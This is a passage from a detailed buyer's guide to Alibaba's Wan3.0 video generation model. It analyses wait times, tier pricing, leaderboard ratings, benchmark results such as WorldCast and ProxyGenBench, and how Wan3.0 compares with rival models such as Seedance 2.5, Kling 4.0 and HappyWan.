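The user can also keep the best draft and enlarge it with other software. Alibaba Cloud sells a tool for this, made by PixVerse, for 0.15 yuan per second in Beijing. Four 30-second drafts there cost 36 yuan before the discount, and enlarging one adds 4.5 yuan. The total is 40.5 yuan, compared with 144 yuan for four attempts at 1080p. The enlarged video keeps the performance the user chose, but the software cannot recover detail missing from the draft, and a misspelled sign will stay misspelled.

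### How long a clip takes

Alibaba Cloud says the wait for a video is usually one to five minutes, but doesn't say for what length or resolution. In a sample response in its documentation, a 5-second clip at 720p took almost 12 minutes on 6 August, the first day of the beta.

This record shows no sign of a queue, since the recorded start of the work came only 0.055 seconds after submission. Queues were still a plausible cause of delays during the beta. Alibaba may count a task as started before a processor is free, and this example from a manual may not be typical.

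OpenRouter measured how long its customers waited between submitting a request and receiving a finished video. The median was 124 seconds for Standard in September and 168 seconds for Prime in early December. Prime produced 2.4 seconds of video per minute of waiting, which, given the median wait, suggests that a typical clip was about 7 seconds long. At that rate, a 30-second clip would take 12.5 minutes, far longer than Alibaba's usual range. This estimate is rough because part of the wait may be the same for every clip, while the computing work can grow faster than the clip's length.

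Some requests fail. Over three days in September, 89.65% of Standard requests through OpenRouter returned a video, compared with 97.81% of Prime requests over three days in December. Failed requests take time even when they aren't charged for, so a program that makes many clips needs to resubmit them automatically.

Each rejected attempt adds to the wait as well as the price. If a clip takes 12.5 minutes to generate and one in four is usable, a user who makes one attempt at a time waits an average of 50 minutes for a usable clip. Submitting four requests at once can shorten the wait, but the user pays for all four even if the first is good.

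### Standard or Prime

Alibaba doesn't say how much faster Prime is, and the OpenRouter medians aren't a reliable comparison. Prime's median time is longer, but the measurements are more than two months apart, and customers may have used the two versions for clips of different lengths and resolutions.

Prime's list price is 36% to 40% higher than Standard's in dollars and 50% higher in yuan. While the discount on Standard lasts, Prime costs about twice as much. A 30-second clip at 1080p costs $4.20 more with Prime. If an employee whose time costs $60 an hour has nothing else to do while waiting, Prime is worth the extra money only if it saves more than 4.2 minutes per clip. Prime makes more sense for someone revising a prompt with a client in the room than for a company that generates product clips overnight.

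Requesting Prime also doesn't guarantee that Prime will make the video. When capacity is short, Alibaba runs some Prime requests on Standard and charges the Standard price, so customers may lose the extra speed at the busiest times. The `served_model` field in the API's response shows which version made the video.

A small test can show whether Prime is worth the money for a particular job. The user submits the same ten prompts to both versions at about the same time, with the same video length and resolution, and uses the submission and completion times in the responses to compare how long each version takes. The comparison should exclude any Prime request that ran on Standard. With 5-second clips at 480p, the test costs about $6 at list prices.

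## How good the videos are in tests and in use

On public leaderboards, where people choose between two unlabelled videos, Wan3.0 ranks close behind the best models and level with several others. It did less well in two academic tests from autumn 2026, where it often showed the steps of a process in the wrong order, or kept the layout of a scene but gave someone the wrong clothes. A voter who sees a clip once may not notice such mistakes, but they can make the clip useless for a particular job.

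### What to judge in a 30-second clip

It is best to watch the whole clip once at normal speed, as its audience will, and then check for specific faults:

| What to judge | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Following the prompt | List every person, object, action and spoken line in the prompt. Tick each one off only if it comes in the right order and the right person does it |
| Identity across shots | Pause just before and just after each cut and compare faces, hair, clothes and props |
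| Believable motion | Watch at half speed without sound. Look at hands touching objects, feet on the ground, and things that appear or vanish |
| Speech and lips | Check that the right person speaks, in the right voice, and that the lips start and stop with the words |
| Unwanted cuts | Count the shots and compare the number with the prompt |

How much a fault matters depends on the job. A coat that changes colour ruins a short drama but may pass unnoticed in a crowd scene.

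### Comparing two models fairly

A company choosing between Wan3.0 and another model can run its own test:

1. Write at least 20 prompts for the kind of video the company needs.
2. Use the same length, resolution and shape for both models. Either leave prompt rewriting on for both or give both the same finished prompt.
3. Make three clips per prompt with each model and keep all of them, including the bad ones. Record any request that returns no video.
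4. Rename the files, remove any visible marks that identify the model, and shuffle which clip comes first.
5. Ask people who don't know which model made which clip to pick the better one. Allow ties, and have them note faults separately.

NVIDIA uses much the same design in a tool for its own researchers. According to NVIDIA's *Arena*, annotators see two anonymous models' outputs for the same input and choose one.

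The order in which two clips are shown can change which one an AI judge prefers. In *ProxyGenBench*, Tang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had an AI model compare 50 pairs of videos, one made with an extra guide video and one without. In the first order, the model preferred the guided video 40 times and the other one 8 times. When the researchers swapped the order and counted only the choices that stayed the same, the guided video won 35 times and the other one never did. Human judges may be less sensitive to order, but shuffling the clips is easy.

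At list prices, the Wan3.0 half of this test (60 clips of 30 seconds) costs $90 at 480p or $180 at 720p.

#### Why ten comparisons settle very little

Suppose one model wins seven of ten comparisons. Two equally good models would produce a result at least that lopsided 34% of the time. The model's true share of wins could plausibly be from 35% to 93%.

The next table assumes that the better model wins 60% of comparisons in the long run. The middle column gives the number of wins at which luck becomes an unlikely explanation, meaning that equal models would produce a result that lopsided less than 5% of the time. The last column gives the chance that the better model wins at least that many.

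| Comparisons | Wins needed | Chance that the better model reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 5% |
| 50 | 33 | 24% |
| 100 | 61 | 46% |
| 200 | 115 | 79% |
| 400 | 221 | 98% |

With ten comparisons, the worse model even comes out ahead 17% of the time, and another 20% of tests end in a draw.

These figures assume that every comparison is independent. Three attempts at the same prompt are not independent, because a prompt that suits one model will usually suit it all three times. Sixty comparisons from 20 prompts are therefore weaker evidence than 60 from 60 different prompts.

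A small test is still useful for finding large faults. If none of ten clips is usable, the true share of usable clips is probably below 26%, which may be all a buyer needs to know.

### Preference leaderboards

Leaderboards avoid the problem of small samples by collecting thousands of votes. Two companies run leaderboards that rank Wan3.0. Arena (2026) has a website whose users vote on pairs of anonymous outputs, and Artificial Analysis tests AI models. Arena had collected almost a million votes for text-to-video and 2.7 million for image-to-video by 1 December.

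#### From a rating gap to a share of wins

Both sites give each model a rating on a scale like the Elo scale in chess. Arena calculates its scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method for paired choices, as Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* explains for one of the site's other boards. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected share of votes for A is

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

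Only the gap matters, so adding 100 points to every model would change nothing. Here are some gaps from the boards discussed below:

| Gap | Expected wins for the higher-rated model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 13 points | 52% | MiniMax H3 over Wan3.0, image-to-video with sound (Artificial Analysis) |
| 27 points | 54% | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash over Wan3.0, image-to-video (Arena) |
| 65 points | 59% | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash over Wan3.0, text-to-video (Arena) |
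| 151 points | 70% | Wan3.0 over Wan2.6, text-to-video (Arena) |
| 300 points | 85% | None among the leading models |

PonPon's *AI Video Benchmarks Explained*, an article on a commercial AI site, advises readers to treat models within 30 to 50 points of each other as tied. That is sensible advice for choosing a model, since the higher-rated model wins only 57% of comparisons at a 50-point gap. With enough votes, though, a gap of that size reflects a real difference in voters' preferences, not just noise.

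A win also doesn't mean that either clip was usable, because voters pick the better video even when both are bad.

#### At launch

Wan3.0's best early result was in editing. In August it ranked first on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard for video editing with sound, with 1,189 points (±7) from 5,225 votes. These figures come from Atlas Cloud, which cautioned that the leaderboard could change.

Daily News' *Chinese AI Models Surge in Arena Rankings*, a short summary on a little-known site, put Wan3.0 in the top three of Arena's "video benchmark" soon after the launch. It gave no score and did not identify which of Arena's three video boards it was referring to. By December, Wan3.0 was eighth in text-to-video and sixth in image-to-video. Newer models partly explain the lower ranks, but four of the seven models above it in text-to-video came out before it did. If the summary was about text-to-video,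 Wan3.0 probably also lost points as more votes came in, or older models were added to the board late.

#### In December

The table combines Arena's two leaderboards from 1 December with Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, a leaderboard for image-to-video with sound that includes models released as late as October. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Model | Arena, text-to-video | Arena, image-to-video | Artificial Analysis, image-to-video with sound |
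|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash (Google) | 1,541 | 1,510 | – |
| Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash (Google) | 1,514 | 1,488 | 1,132 ± 17 |
| Kling 4.0 (Kuaishou) | 1,505 | 1,498 | – |
| Seedance 2.5 (ByteDance) | 1,487 | 1,495 | 1,138 ± 17 |
| Grok Imagine Video 1.5 (SpaceXAI) | 1,487 | 1,453 | 1,067 ± 17 |
| Seedance 2.0 (ByteDance) | 1,480 | 1,479 | 1,121 ± 18 |
| **Wan3.0 (Alibaba)** | **1,476** | **1,483** | **1,127 ± 16** |
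| MiniMax H3 (MiniMax) | 1,456 | 1,495 | 1,140 ± 16 |
| Veo 3.1 (Google) | 1,364 | – | 1,028 ± 17 |

Wan3.0 ranks fifth on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, but given the margin of error, it could be anywhere from first to seventh. The leader, MiniMax H3, is 13 points ahead, with a combined margin of error of about 23 points. In a direct comparison, H3 could therefore win between 49% and 55% of the votes. The eighth model is 35 points behind the seventh.

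Arena's December leaderboards don't show margins of error, but in May the margins for the leading text-to-video models were 7 to 14 points. If each model's margin is now about 10 points, a gap smaller than roughly 14 points could be due to chance. By that standard, Wan3.0 is clearly behind Kling 4.0 and Google's Gemini Omni models in text-to-video, and level with both versions of Seedance and with Grok. In image-to-video, only Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash is clearly ahead of Wan3.0, while Kling 4.0's 15-point lead is borderline. A company running its own test would need about 200 comparisons to have a good chance of detecting even the largest of these gaps.

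Wan3.0 is a large improvement on Wan2.7. In August, before Wan3.0 was added, Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* put Wan2.7 at 1,085 and Seedance 2.0 at 1,191. With that gap, Seedance would be expected to win about 65% of votes between the two. On Artificial Analysis' newer board, Wan3.0 is 6 points ahead of Seedance 2.0. The comparison is rough because the August board counted votes from the public, while the newer one counts only votes from evaluators Artificial Analysis has vetted. Arena's image-to-video board shows a smaller gain, with Wan3.0 scoring 54 points more than Wan2.7.

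These results provide little evidence about the quality of 30-second clips. Arena lists the median cost of a Wan3.0 video as $2.00, which pays for 10 seconds at 1080p or 20 seconds at 720p at Alibaba's list prices. Most Arena voters have therefore probably never seen a 30-second Wan3.0 clip.

### Getting the steps in the right order

*WorldCast* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can work out how a process unfolds. In each of the 320 cases, the model receives a prompt and one or more pictures and has to produce a sequence of steps. In one case, two table-tennis balls are tied to a weight under water, and the model has to show what happens after someone cuts one string. The freed ball should rise, and the weight should sink and pull the other ball down.

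The researchers tested Wan3.0 and two other video systems, along with nine image generators. For each video, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra picked out the frames that best showed the requested steps. A second OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, then scored the frames with the help of hints that people had written for each case. The final score is

$$\text{score} = 100 \times (0.4\,T + 0.4\,C + 0.2\,V)$$

where $T$ is how fully the sequence completes the task, $C$ is whether each step could plausibly cause the next, and $V$ is whether objects and background stay the same. All three run from 0 to 1.

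| Type of task | Wan3.0 | Seedance 2.0 | Gemini Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out steps listed in the prompt | 51.9 | 53.3 | 45.6 |
| Show how a physical event unfolds | 47.3 | 53.4 | 50.2 |
| Work out the steps towards a stated goal | 38.5 | 48.7 | 41.0 |
| Apply a material's properties from a picture | 42.7 | 40.8 | 47.2 |
| Follow marks or a route drawn on a picture | 42.7 | 56.6 | 42.7 |
| Apply an illustrated procedure to a new scene | 35.5 | 55.4 | 49.9 |
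| Reach a result shown in a picture | 29.6 | 43.3 | 33.0 |
| Follow the rules of a game or puzzle | 17.2 | 17.7 | 16.2 |
| **Overall** | **39.9** | **47.2** | **41.6** |

Wan3.0 came last of the three. The team generated all the videos three times, and Wan3.0's overall score varied by only about 0.35 points, so an unlucky run doesn't explain its 1.7-point gap to Gemini Omni. A different set of cases could still change that gap.

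Wan3.0 was almost level with Seedance 2.0 when the prompt listed every step, but 20 points behind when it had to take the procedure from an illustrated manual. Yan and colleagues also show an assembly task in which Wan3.0 failed to find the correct order. Users who want a cooking or assembly video are therefore likely to get better results by writing out the steps in the prompt than by relying on the model to infer them from pictures.

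OpenAI's image generator GPT-Image-2.5 scored 72.8 by producing one still after another, with the language model GPT-6 Astra guiding each step. So planning is probably a bigger obstacle for the video models than drawing. Wan3.0 users can work around this by making a still for each step with an image generator, then using each pair of neighbouring stills as the first and last frames of a short clip.

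The judge received only selected frames, so WorldCast does not measure smooth motion, sound or lip movements. The frame selection seems reliable, since the scores had a correlation of 0.95 with those obtained when three people chose the frames for 100 videos. The judge's preferences also matched those of human experts in at least 86% of the pairs where the experts had a clear favourite.

### Keeping people, places and actions straight

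ProxyGenBench is closer to how a film or advertising studio might use Wan3.0. The model receives a reference video called a proxy, a rough 3D animation with simple shapes in place of people and props. It should keep the proxy's layout, camera movements and timing, and turn the shapes into a realistic scene that matches the prompt and any reference images or voices. The team, which includes employees of the Chinese technology company Tencent, built 312 cases from 60 scenes, 294 of them with a proxy. The standard clip was 15 seconds long at 720p, and the team kept one video per model for each case.

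Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each video against a checklist of up to 32 points. Twelve of them concern structure, such as the number of people, the order of events and the camera plan. The main score, called Strict, penalises structural mistakes heavily:

$$S = Q\rho^2$$

$Q$ is the average score for structure, completion and matching, and $\rho$ is the share of the 12 structural checks that the video passes. If a video averages 0.8 and passes nine of the 12 checks, its score is 0.8 × 0.75² = 0.45.

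These are the results for cases without voice or sound references:

| Model | Structure | Completion | Matching | Strict | Videos that passed all 12 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 0.774 | 0.566 | 0.693 | 0.450 | 14.0% |
| Kling 4.0 | 0.746 | 0.591 | 0.652 | 0.425 | 15.0% |
| Wan3.0 | 0.732 | 0.557 | 0.642 | 0.399 | 16.4% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.698 | 0.505 | 0.642 | 0.375 | 17.4% |
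| MiniMax H3 | 0.639 | 0.539 | 0.667 | 0.344 | 7.2% |

"Completion" measures how well the model replaces the rough shapes with natural people, objects and movements. "Matching" measures whether looks, actions and sounds belong to the right person at the right moment.

Wan3.0's third place is uncertain. On the 190 cases for which every model returned a video, its Strict score was 0.415, with a 95% interval (0.370 to 0.459) that overlaps those of all four rivals. The last column, which is more informative for a buyer, shows that only about one Wan3.0 video in six got the whole structure right, and no model did much better. A studio that needs every position, cut and event to follow its plan should expect many attempts or repairs by hand.

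#### Typical failures

In a bakery scene that Tang and colleagues describe in detail, Wan3.0 passed all 12 structural checks. The seats, the camera and the order of events were right, and the baker pointed to the parcel at the correct moment. But the clothes of the other character, a violinist, changed from one shot to the next.

The same weakness appears in the averages for all the models. The models were good at copying a face from a reference image (0.897) and keeping it consistent across shots (0.909), but much worse at having the right person do the right thing with the right object (0.636). Some videos swapped two characters' faces but not their clothes. When given voice references, the models usually matched the voice to the correct speaker (0.768) but often placed the sound at the wrong moment (0.513). For a dialogue scene, it makes sense to check who is speaking and when before checking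 the faces.

Wan3.0 did relatively well with voice and sound references. Its Strict score of 0.324 was nearly equal to Seedance 2.5's 0.325, and it led 0.364 to 0.303 on the 44 cases that all models completed. No difference in this group was statistically reliable, because the 44 cases came from only nine scenes. Wan3.0's average score rose from 0.584 on all the cases to 0.651 on those 44, while the other models' averages changed little. A missing video scores zero in the benchmark, so Wan3.0 most likely returned nothing for several of the voice and sound requests.

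#### What improved the results

Detailed prompts helped Wan3.0 more than any other model in the test. Its Strict score rose from 0.348 with short prompts to 0.425 with full ones, while Seedance 2.5's rose from 0.434 to 0.458. Even the short prompts were about 1,000 to 2,000 characters long. The full ones had 4,000 to 5,000 and described the characters' looks, the physical interactions and the timing of each shot.

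When the 3D animation used a detailed model instead of plain blocks, Wan3.0's structure score rose slightly, from 0.755 to 0.766, but its completion score fell from 0.587 to 0.531. Wan3.0 tended to copy the animation's stiff poses and awkward contacts instead of correcting them. A studio can put its effort into the prompt instead of refining the animation.

Gemini's judgements matched human ones in 92.9% of the 3,199 cases checked. They were less reliable for actions and sounds, where people confirmed only 71% of the failures Gemini reported. The figures for timing and speech are therefore less certain than those for faces and layout.

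### Alibaba's claims and hands-on tests

Companies that tested Wan3.0 before the formal launch summed it up as "stable, real and textured" (稳定、真实、有质感), according to 文少. By "stable" they meant that characters, props, voices and scene layout stay the same throughout a clip. By "real" they meant natural skin and restrained expressions, without the plastic look of much AI video. One test clip showed a girl with reflections in her eyes, fine hair, a moving white veil and glints on water in the same picture. By "textured" they meant the camera work, the colour and how readily the model adopts the style of a reference picture.

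These testers are not independent users. Their praise appeared in launch-day coverage and closely follows Alibaba's claims about consistency and varied faces. They also described successful clips without saying how many others they threw away.

The claim about realism fits the leaderboards fairly well. Voters who didn't know which model they were watching put Wan3.0 in the leading group, and they would probably have voted against clips in which skin looked like plastic. But the votes reflect more than realism, because a voter may choose a clip for its colours, story or music.

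The claim about stability is harder to accept. Wan3.0 can keep a face and a room the same over several shots, but ProxyGenBench found at least one structural mistake in five out of six videos. Hands-on tests also had mixed results. Segmind's kitchen scene stayed consistent over three shots, but the glasses in the product video that Atlas Cloud described changed shape. Both companies sell access to Wan3.0 and have little reason to invent faults, which makes Atlas Cloud's report more convincing.

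Unwanted cuts seem easier to prevent than a changing prop, since the cuts disappeared from Segmind's ramen clip with a longer prompt that included camera directions.

The Wan team's WanPE study compared clips at the full 30 seconds, but it mainly tested prompt rewriting. ProxyGenBench used 15-second clips. Longer clips have more shots in which a character's coat or voice can change, so ProxyGenBench's results are more likely to overstate than understate how well Wan3.0 performs at 30 seconds.

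During the beta, Yicai named sound and on-screen text as Wan3.0's weaknesses. The model's place on the Artificial Analysis board, where voters hear the soundtrack, suggests that its sound is now at least competitive. There is no similar evidence for on-screen text.

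## Choosing between Wan3.0 and competing models

Voters rate Wan3.0 and its main rivals similarly, so the choice will often depend on limits and prices. The strongest competitor is now Alibaba's own HappyWan, released on 8 December 2026. It makes clips of up to 45 seconds and takes up to 70 pieces of reference material, according to IT之家's *阿里巴巴推出AI视频生成模型HappyWan* (2026). Its list price per second is the same as Wan3.0's. For a new project, Wan3.0's main remaining advantages over HappyWan are document input and the 30% discount that Alibaba Cloud still gave on Standard in late November.

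### The main rivals

ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 makes 30-second clips, twice as long as its predecessor's, and can extend them in several rounds, according to the company's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing*. A request can include up to 30 images, ten videos and ten audio files. Wan3.0 limits reference videos to a total of 15 seconds, while Seedance 2.5 allows 30, according to *Seedance 2.5*, a manual from the reseller Cloudflare.

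ByteDance charges by the token, which makes its prices hard to compare. *阿里HappyWan45秒的胜利，和视频模型算不过来的账*, a contributed analysis on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, converts Seedance 2.5's prices to 1.51 yuan per second at 720p and 3.74 yuan at 1080p. The 720p figure looks about right. A 15-second clip from Seedance 2.0 used about 308,880 tokens, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance announces API pricing for AI video model Seedance 2.0* (2026), and at Seedance 2.5's price of 70 yuan per million tokens, that many would cost 1.44 yuan per second of video. Seedance 2.5 therefore costs roughly two and a half to three times as much as Wan3.0.

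ByteDance added a cheaper version, Seedance 2.5 flash, on 12 November. It costs about 0.99 yuan per second at 720p, its highest resolution, and ByteDance says it is twice as fast as the full model (杨亮, 2026, *字节火山引擎发布 Seedance 2.5 flash 视频模型*).

Kling 4.0, from the short-video company Kuaishou, came out on 15 October. Users can specify up to ten keyframes, which are pictures the video has to pass through, whereas Wan3.0 allows only a first and a last frame. A request can also combine up to 15 images, videos, voices and saved characters or objects (杨亮, 2026, *可灵AI新一代模型Kling 4.0正式上线，支持最高10-bit HDR、30秒原生直出*).

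The table gives the makers' limits and the list prices in China. HappyHorse is Alibaba's other video family.

| Model | Longest single clip | Highest resolution | Sound | Reference material | Documents or webpages | Open weights | Yuan per second, 720p / 1080p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan3.0 | 30 s | 1080p | Yes | 10 images, 5 videos, 5 audio files | Yes | No | 0.6 / 1.2 |
| HappyWan | 45 s | 1080p | Yes | 50 images, 10 videos, 10 audio files | Not listed | None announced | 0.6 / 1.2 |
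| Seedance 2.5 | 30 s | 4K | Yes | 30 images, 10 videos, 10 audio files | Not listed | No | 1.51 / 3.74 |
| Seedance 2.5 flash | 30 s | 720p | Yes | 10 images, 5 videos, 5 audio files | Not listed | No | 0.99 / – |
| Kling 4.0 | 30 s | 4K | Yes, in stereo | 15 items, including saved characters | Not listed | No | – / about 0.5 with a membership |
| HappyHorse | 15 s | 1080p | Yes | Yes | Not listed | No | About 1.0 / 1.7, converted from dollars |
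| Veo 3.1 (Google) | 8 s | At least 1080p | Yes | 3 images | Not listed | No | About 2.8 |
| Wan2.2 | About 5 s | 720p | No | Opening picture | No | Yes | Cost of own hardware |

Resellers may offer a model at lower resolutions than its maker does. Cloudflare lists Seedance 2.5 only at 480p and 720p, and Morphic offers Kling 4.0 at up to 1080p, although Kuaishou, which makes Kling, lists 4K.

MiniMax's H3 (also known as Hailuo 3) and Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash also belong on a shortlist because of their high ratings. Buyers should check current limits and prices with MiniMax and Google, since Google's older Veo 3.1 is a poor guide to Gemini Omni. H3 seems less suitable than Wan3.0 for scenes in which everyone has a planned position, because it got the whole structure right less than half as often in ProxyGenBench.

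It is unclear whether FLUX 3, from the German company Black Forest Labs, is an alternative to Wan3.0. *Wan 3.0 Ecosystem Signals* quotes a social media post that listed it among upcoming video models, with a release date of 4 August. The list was a rumour, although it gave the right date for Wan3.0. Black Forest Labs is best known for image generators, so buyers should confirm that FLUX 3 makes video before comparing it with Wan3.0.

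OpenAI's Sora is no longer an option. 钛媒体 reported that OpenAI announced Sora's closure on 24 March, shut the app on 26 April and ended API access on 24 September. Analysts quoted in the article estimated that Sora cost about $15 million a day to run, while the app earned about $1.4 million in total.

### Were 30 seconds and document input unusual?

Wan3.0's 30-second limit was unusually long in August, but Seedance 2.5 already offered it. ByteDance had released that model in its own apps on 31 July, six days before the Wan3.0 beta. Most other models made much shorter clips. Kling 3.0 was limited to 15 seconds, according to Apiframe's *Kling API*, and so was HappyHorse. Kling 4.0 matched the 30-second limit in October, and HappyWan now makes longer clips, so the limit no longer sets Wan3.0 apart.

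Some rivals can also continue a video for longer. Veo 3.1 can extend a video by about 7 seconds up to 20 times, for a total of 148 seconds, and Kuaishou has announced extensions of up to two minutes for Kling 4.0. To make a longer video with Wan3.0, the user has to trim the clip, extend the end and join the pieces in an editing program.

Document input is still rare. In August, Morphic wrote that no other mainstream video model read documents in this way. The published input lists for Seedance 2.5 and Kling 4.0 do not include documents or webpages, and Alibaba's launch text for HappyWan mentions only images, video and audio. Alibaba may add documents to HappyWan later, since it already has the technology.

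Wan3.0's document input mostly saves a step, because a language model can also read a report and write a timed prompt for any of these models. The user can correct that prompt before generating the video. With document input, the user doesn't see how Wan3.0 has interpreted the source until the video is finished.

### Choosing by job

#### A single advertisement

For a single advertisement, how the product looks and the resolution usually matter more than the price per second. A 30-second clip at 1080p costs 36 yuan with Wan3.0 and about 112 yuan with Seedance 2.5. The difference is about $11 per clip, so even with a few attempts, the extra cost is much less than that of an hour of an editor's time.

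Wan3.0's main drawback is its 1080p limit, which matters for a large screen or a client who asks for 4K. 杨亮 reported that Seedance 2.5 also has a Draft mode, in which users pick a sample and then generate the final version. That could avoid much of the waste in drafting with Wan3.0, where a good 480p draft doesn't guarantee a good 1080p video.

The choice is different for a shop that needs hundreds of product clips. At 1080p, Seedance 2.5 would have to produce usable clips about three times as often as Wan3.0 to match its cost per usable clip. If 40% of Wan3.0's clips are usable, Seedance 2.5 can't match that cost, because it would need a success rate of about 120%.

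#### A serial with recurring characters

A serial needs the same faces, clothes, voices and rooms in every episode, so the choice depends mainly on how much reference material each model can use reliably. Wan3.0's limit of ten images is tight, since two pictures of each of four characters and one of each of three rooms already make 11. Wan3.0 also can't combine reference images with a first frame, so a clip that starts from the exact last frame of the previous one can't also use the characters' reference pictures.

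Kling 4.0 is a strong candidate because users can save a character's face and voice and reuse them in each episode, as Morphic suggests. Seedance 2.5 allows three times as many images as Wan3.0. Seedance has about 69% of the Chinese market for models used in AI dramas and animated comics, and Kling has about 17%, according to third-party figures quoted by 钛媒体. Seedance's lead comes partly from ByteDance's other businesses, which supply the stories and the audience, so it doesn't reflect quality alone.

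HappyWan has the highest reference limit, but reviewers disagree about how well it works. One tester cited by 钛媒体 found that results became unstable with more than 30 references. 爱范儿's *实测阿里 HappyWan，我终于体会到了 AI 拍大片的快乐* (2026) filled every slot for a trailer set in ten worlds and reported that the heroine's face and watch stayed the same. That result comes from a single clip published on launch day. It makes sense to start with a few well-chosen pictures and add more only if something goes wrong.

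Alibaba acknowledges that HappyWan still has trouble with where people stand after a cut, and recommends guiding it with sketches, floor plans or rough 3D animations. In Tang and colleagues' tests, the animations raised the score for consistent positions across cuts from 0.833 to 0.952, though the tests covered only 14 pairs of videos from five scenes. Wan3.0 accepts up to 15 seconds of such an animation as a reference video, so one animation can't guide a whole 30-second clip, whereas Seedance 2.5 accepts 30 seconds.

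#### An explainer made from a report

Wan3.0 has its clearest advantage in this job because it can take the report itself as input. It suits a short introduction with one or two large figures. Its drawbacks are the 30-second limit and unreliable small text.

For someone who plans to write a script anyway, HappyWan is probably the better choice. The extra 15 seconds leave room for about 37 more spoken words. Alibaba claims that HappyWan renders Chinese and English text much more accurately, but 爱范儿 still found garbled characters on the pieces in a chess scene.

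#### Work that must run on one's own machines

Users who need open weights can't use Wan3.0 or any of the other recent models in the table. Wan2.2 has open weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, but its clips last only about five seconds and have no sound.

A company can try Wan2.2 through Alibaba's API before buying hardware. At the model's release, the larger versions cost $0.02 per second at 480p, according to *Mixture of Video Experts*. Other models, such as Tencent's HunyuanVideo and Lightricks' LTX-Video, are also worth testing.

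The choice also depends on why the work has to stay in-house. If the only requirement is that data stay in Europe, Wan3.0's Frankfurt service may be enough. No hosted model is suitable if unpublished material must not leave the company.

### One 30-second clip or several short ones

A single long clip is usually more consistent than several short ones, because the model generates all the shots with the same information about faces, light and voices. For each new clip, a model has only the material the user attaches. Longer clips also mean fewer joins. A three-minute episode takes 36 clips of 5 seconds, six of 30 seconds or four of 45 seconds.

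Short clips give the user more control, because the user can approve each shot before paying for the next, reorder the shots and use a different model for a difficult one. They are also safer for complicated movement. 钛媒体 reported that ByteDance describes fights and group dances as risky with Seedance 2.5 and advises trying them in short clips before making a 30-second one.

#### What a failed attempt costs

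A short clip can fail even if nothing in it is wrong, because it may not match the others. For an advertisement with six 5-second shots, the expected costs are

$$C_{\text{long}} = \frac{6c}{q^6}, \qquad C_{\text{short}} = \frac{c}{q} + \frac{5c}{qm}$$

Here $c$ is the price of a 5-second clip, 6 yuan on Wan3.0 at 1080p, and $q$ is the chance that a shot is good. $m$ is the chance that a good shot also matches the first one, which has nothing to match. The next table assumes that half of the good shots match ($m = 0.5$):

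| Chance that a shot is good | One long clip, average cost | Six short clips, average cost | Long clip is cheaper if fewer than this share of good shots match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 137 yuan | 83 yuan | 29% |
| 90% | 68 yuan | 73 yuan | 55% |
| 95% | 49 yuan | 69 yuan | 74% |

So the better the model handles each shot, the stronger the case for a single long clip. The formula assumes that shots fail independently and leaves out the time spent joining them.

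*Seedance 2.0* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often short clips succeed. In ByteDance's evaluation, 85% of Seedance 2.0's videos scored at least 3 on a 1-to-5 scale for following the prompt, compared with 59% for Kling 3.0 and 54% for Veo 3.1. These are older models, and ByteDance was judging its own product against its rivals. A clip also has to pass on motion and sound, so the share that passes on everything can't be higher than these figures. A success rate of 80% per shot is probably optimistic for a demanding prompt.

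#### Repairing part of a clip

With Wan3.0, a user can fix a bad 5-second shot in a long clip by cutting it out, editing it and putting it back. At 1080p this costs 12 yuan, a third of the price of a new 30-second clip.

HappyWan can change a chosen time range within a clip. 爱范儿 used this to replace a glass of iced water with a white mug and saw no changes outside the selected five seconds. Morphic describes a similar feature in Wan3.0, but users first have to shorten clips longer than 15 seconds.

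Trimming the input video may save money with HappyWan too. HappyWan charges for both input and output video, at the same rate on Standard. If Alibaba bills the whole clip, as it does with Wan3.0, changing two seconds of a 45-second video at 1080p would cost 108 yuan, twice as much as generating a new video of the same length. On Prime, the price for input video is 40% lower.

### Why Alibaba had both Wan and HappyHorse

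According to the video software company invideo, HappyHorse reached first place in text-to-video and image-to-video on Artificial Analysis around 7 April 2026 without its maker's name, and Alibaba revealed about three days later that it had made the model. Version 1.1 followed on 22 June.

The Wan and HappyHorse families seem to have come from different teams. Atlas Cloud's *HappyHorse-1.0 Takes First Place, API Coming Soon* describes a "dual-engine" arrangement in Alibaba's ATH division, with Tongyi Lab focused on basic research and a second team with a business background. This is a reseller's interpretation, and the products overlapped more than it implies. Both generated short films and advertisements with sound, and Alibaba sold both through Model Studio.

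Alibaba has now combined the two efforts. It says a laboratory in ATH built HappyWan based on Wan and HappyHorse, concentrating staff and computing power on the new model. This suggests that running two teams had become too expensive, or at least a poor use of scarce chips. The launch text does not mention further versions of either older family.

Teams have little reason to choose HappyHorse over Wan3.0 today, unless they prefer HappyHorse's look. It makes clips half as long as Wan3.0's and costs $0.14 per second at 720p and $0.24 at 1080p, according to okmiku's *Alibaba HappyHorse-1.0*. Wan3.0's list prices are $0.10 and $0.20.

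### Competition on price and release dates

Chinese developers release new models within days or weeks of each other. ByteDance opened the Seedance 2.5 API on 7 August, one day after the Wan3.0 beta began. 凤凰网科技's *字节Seedance 2.5视频模型API上线，原生支持30秒视频直出* (2026) reported that ByteDance also discounted its older models for a month that day. The cheapest of these, Seedance 2.0 mini, fell to about 0.2 yuan per second at 720p, a third of Wan3.0's list price.

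ByteDance raised the price of its best model, however. Seedance 2.5 costs 70 yuan per million tokens for requests without video input, 24 yuan more than Seedance 2.0, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称Seedance 2.5将于今日下午两点开放API公测* (2026). For customers who don't need the best quality, the flash version released three months later costs about as much per second as Seedance 2.0 did, and ByteDance says it is better overall than Seedance 2.0.

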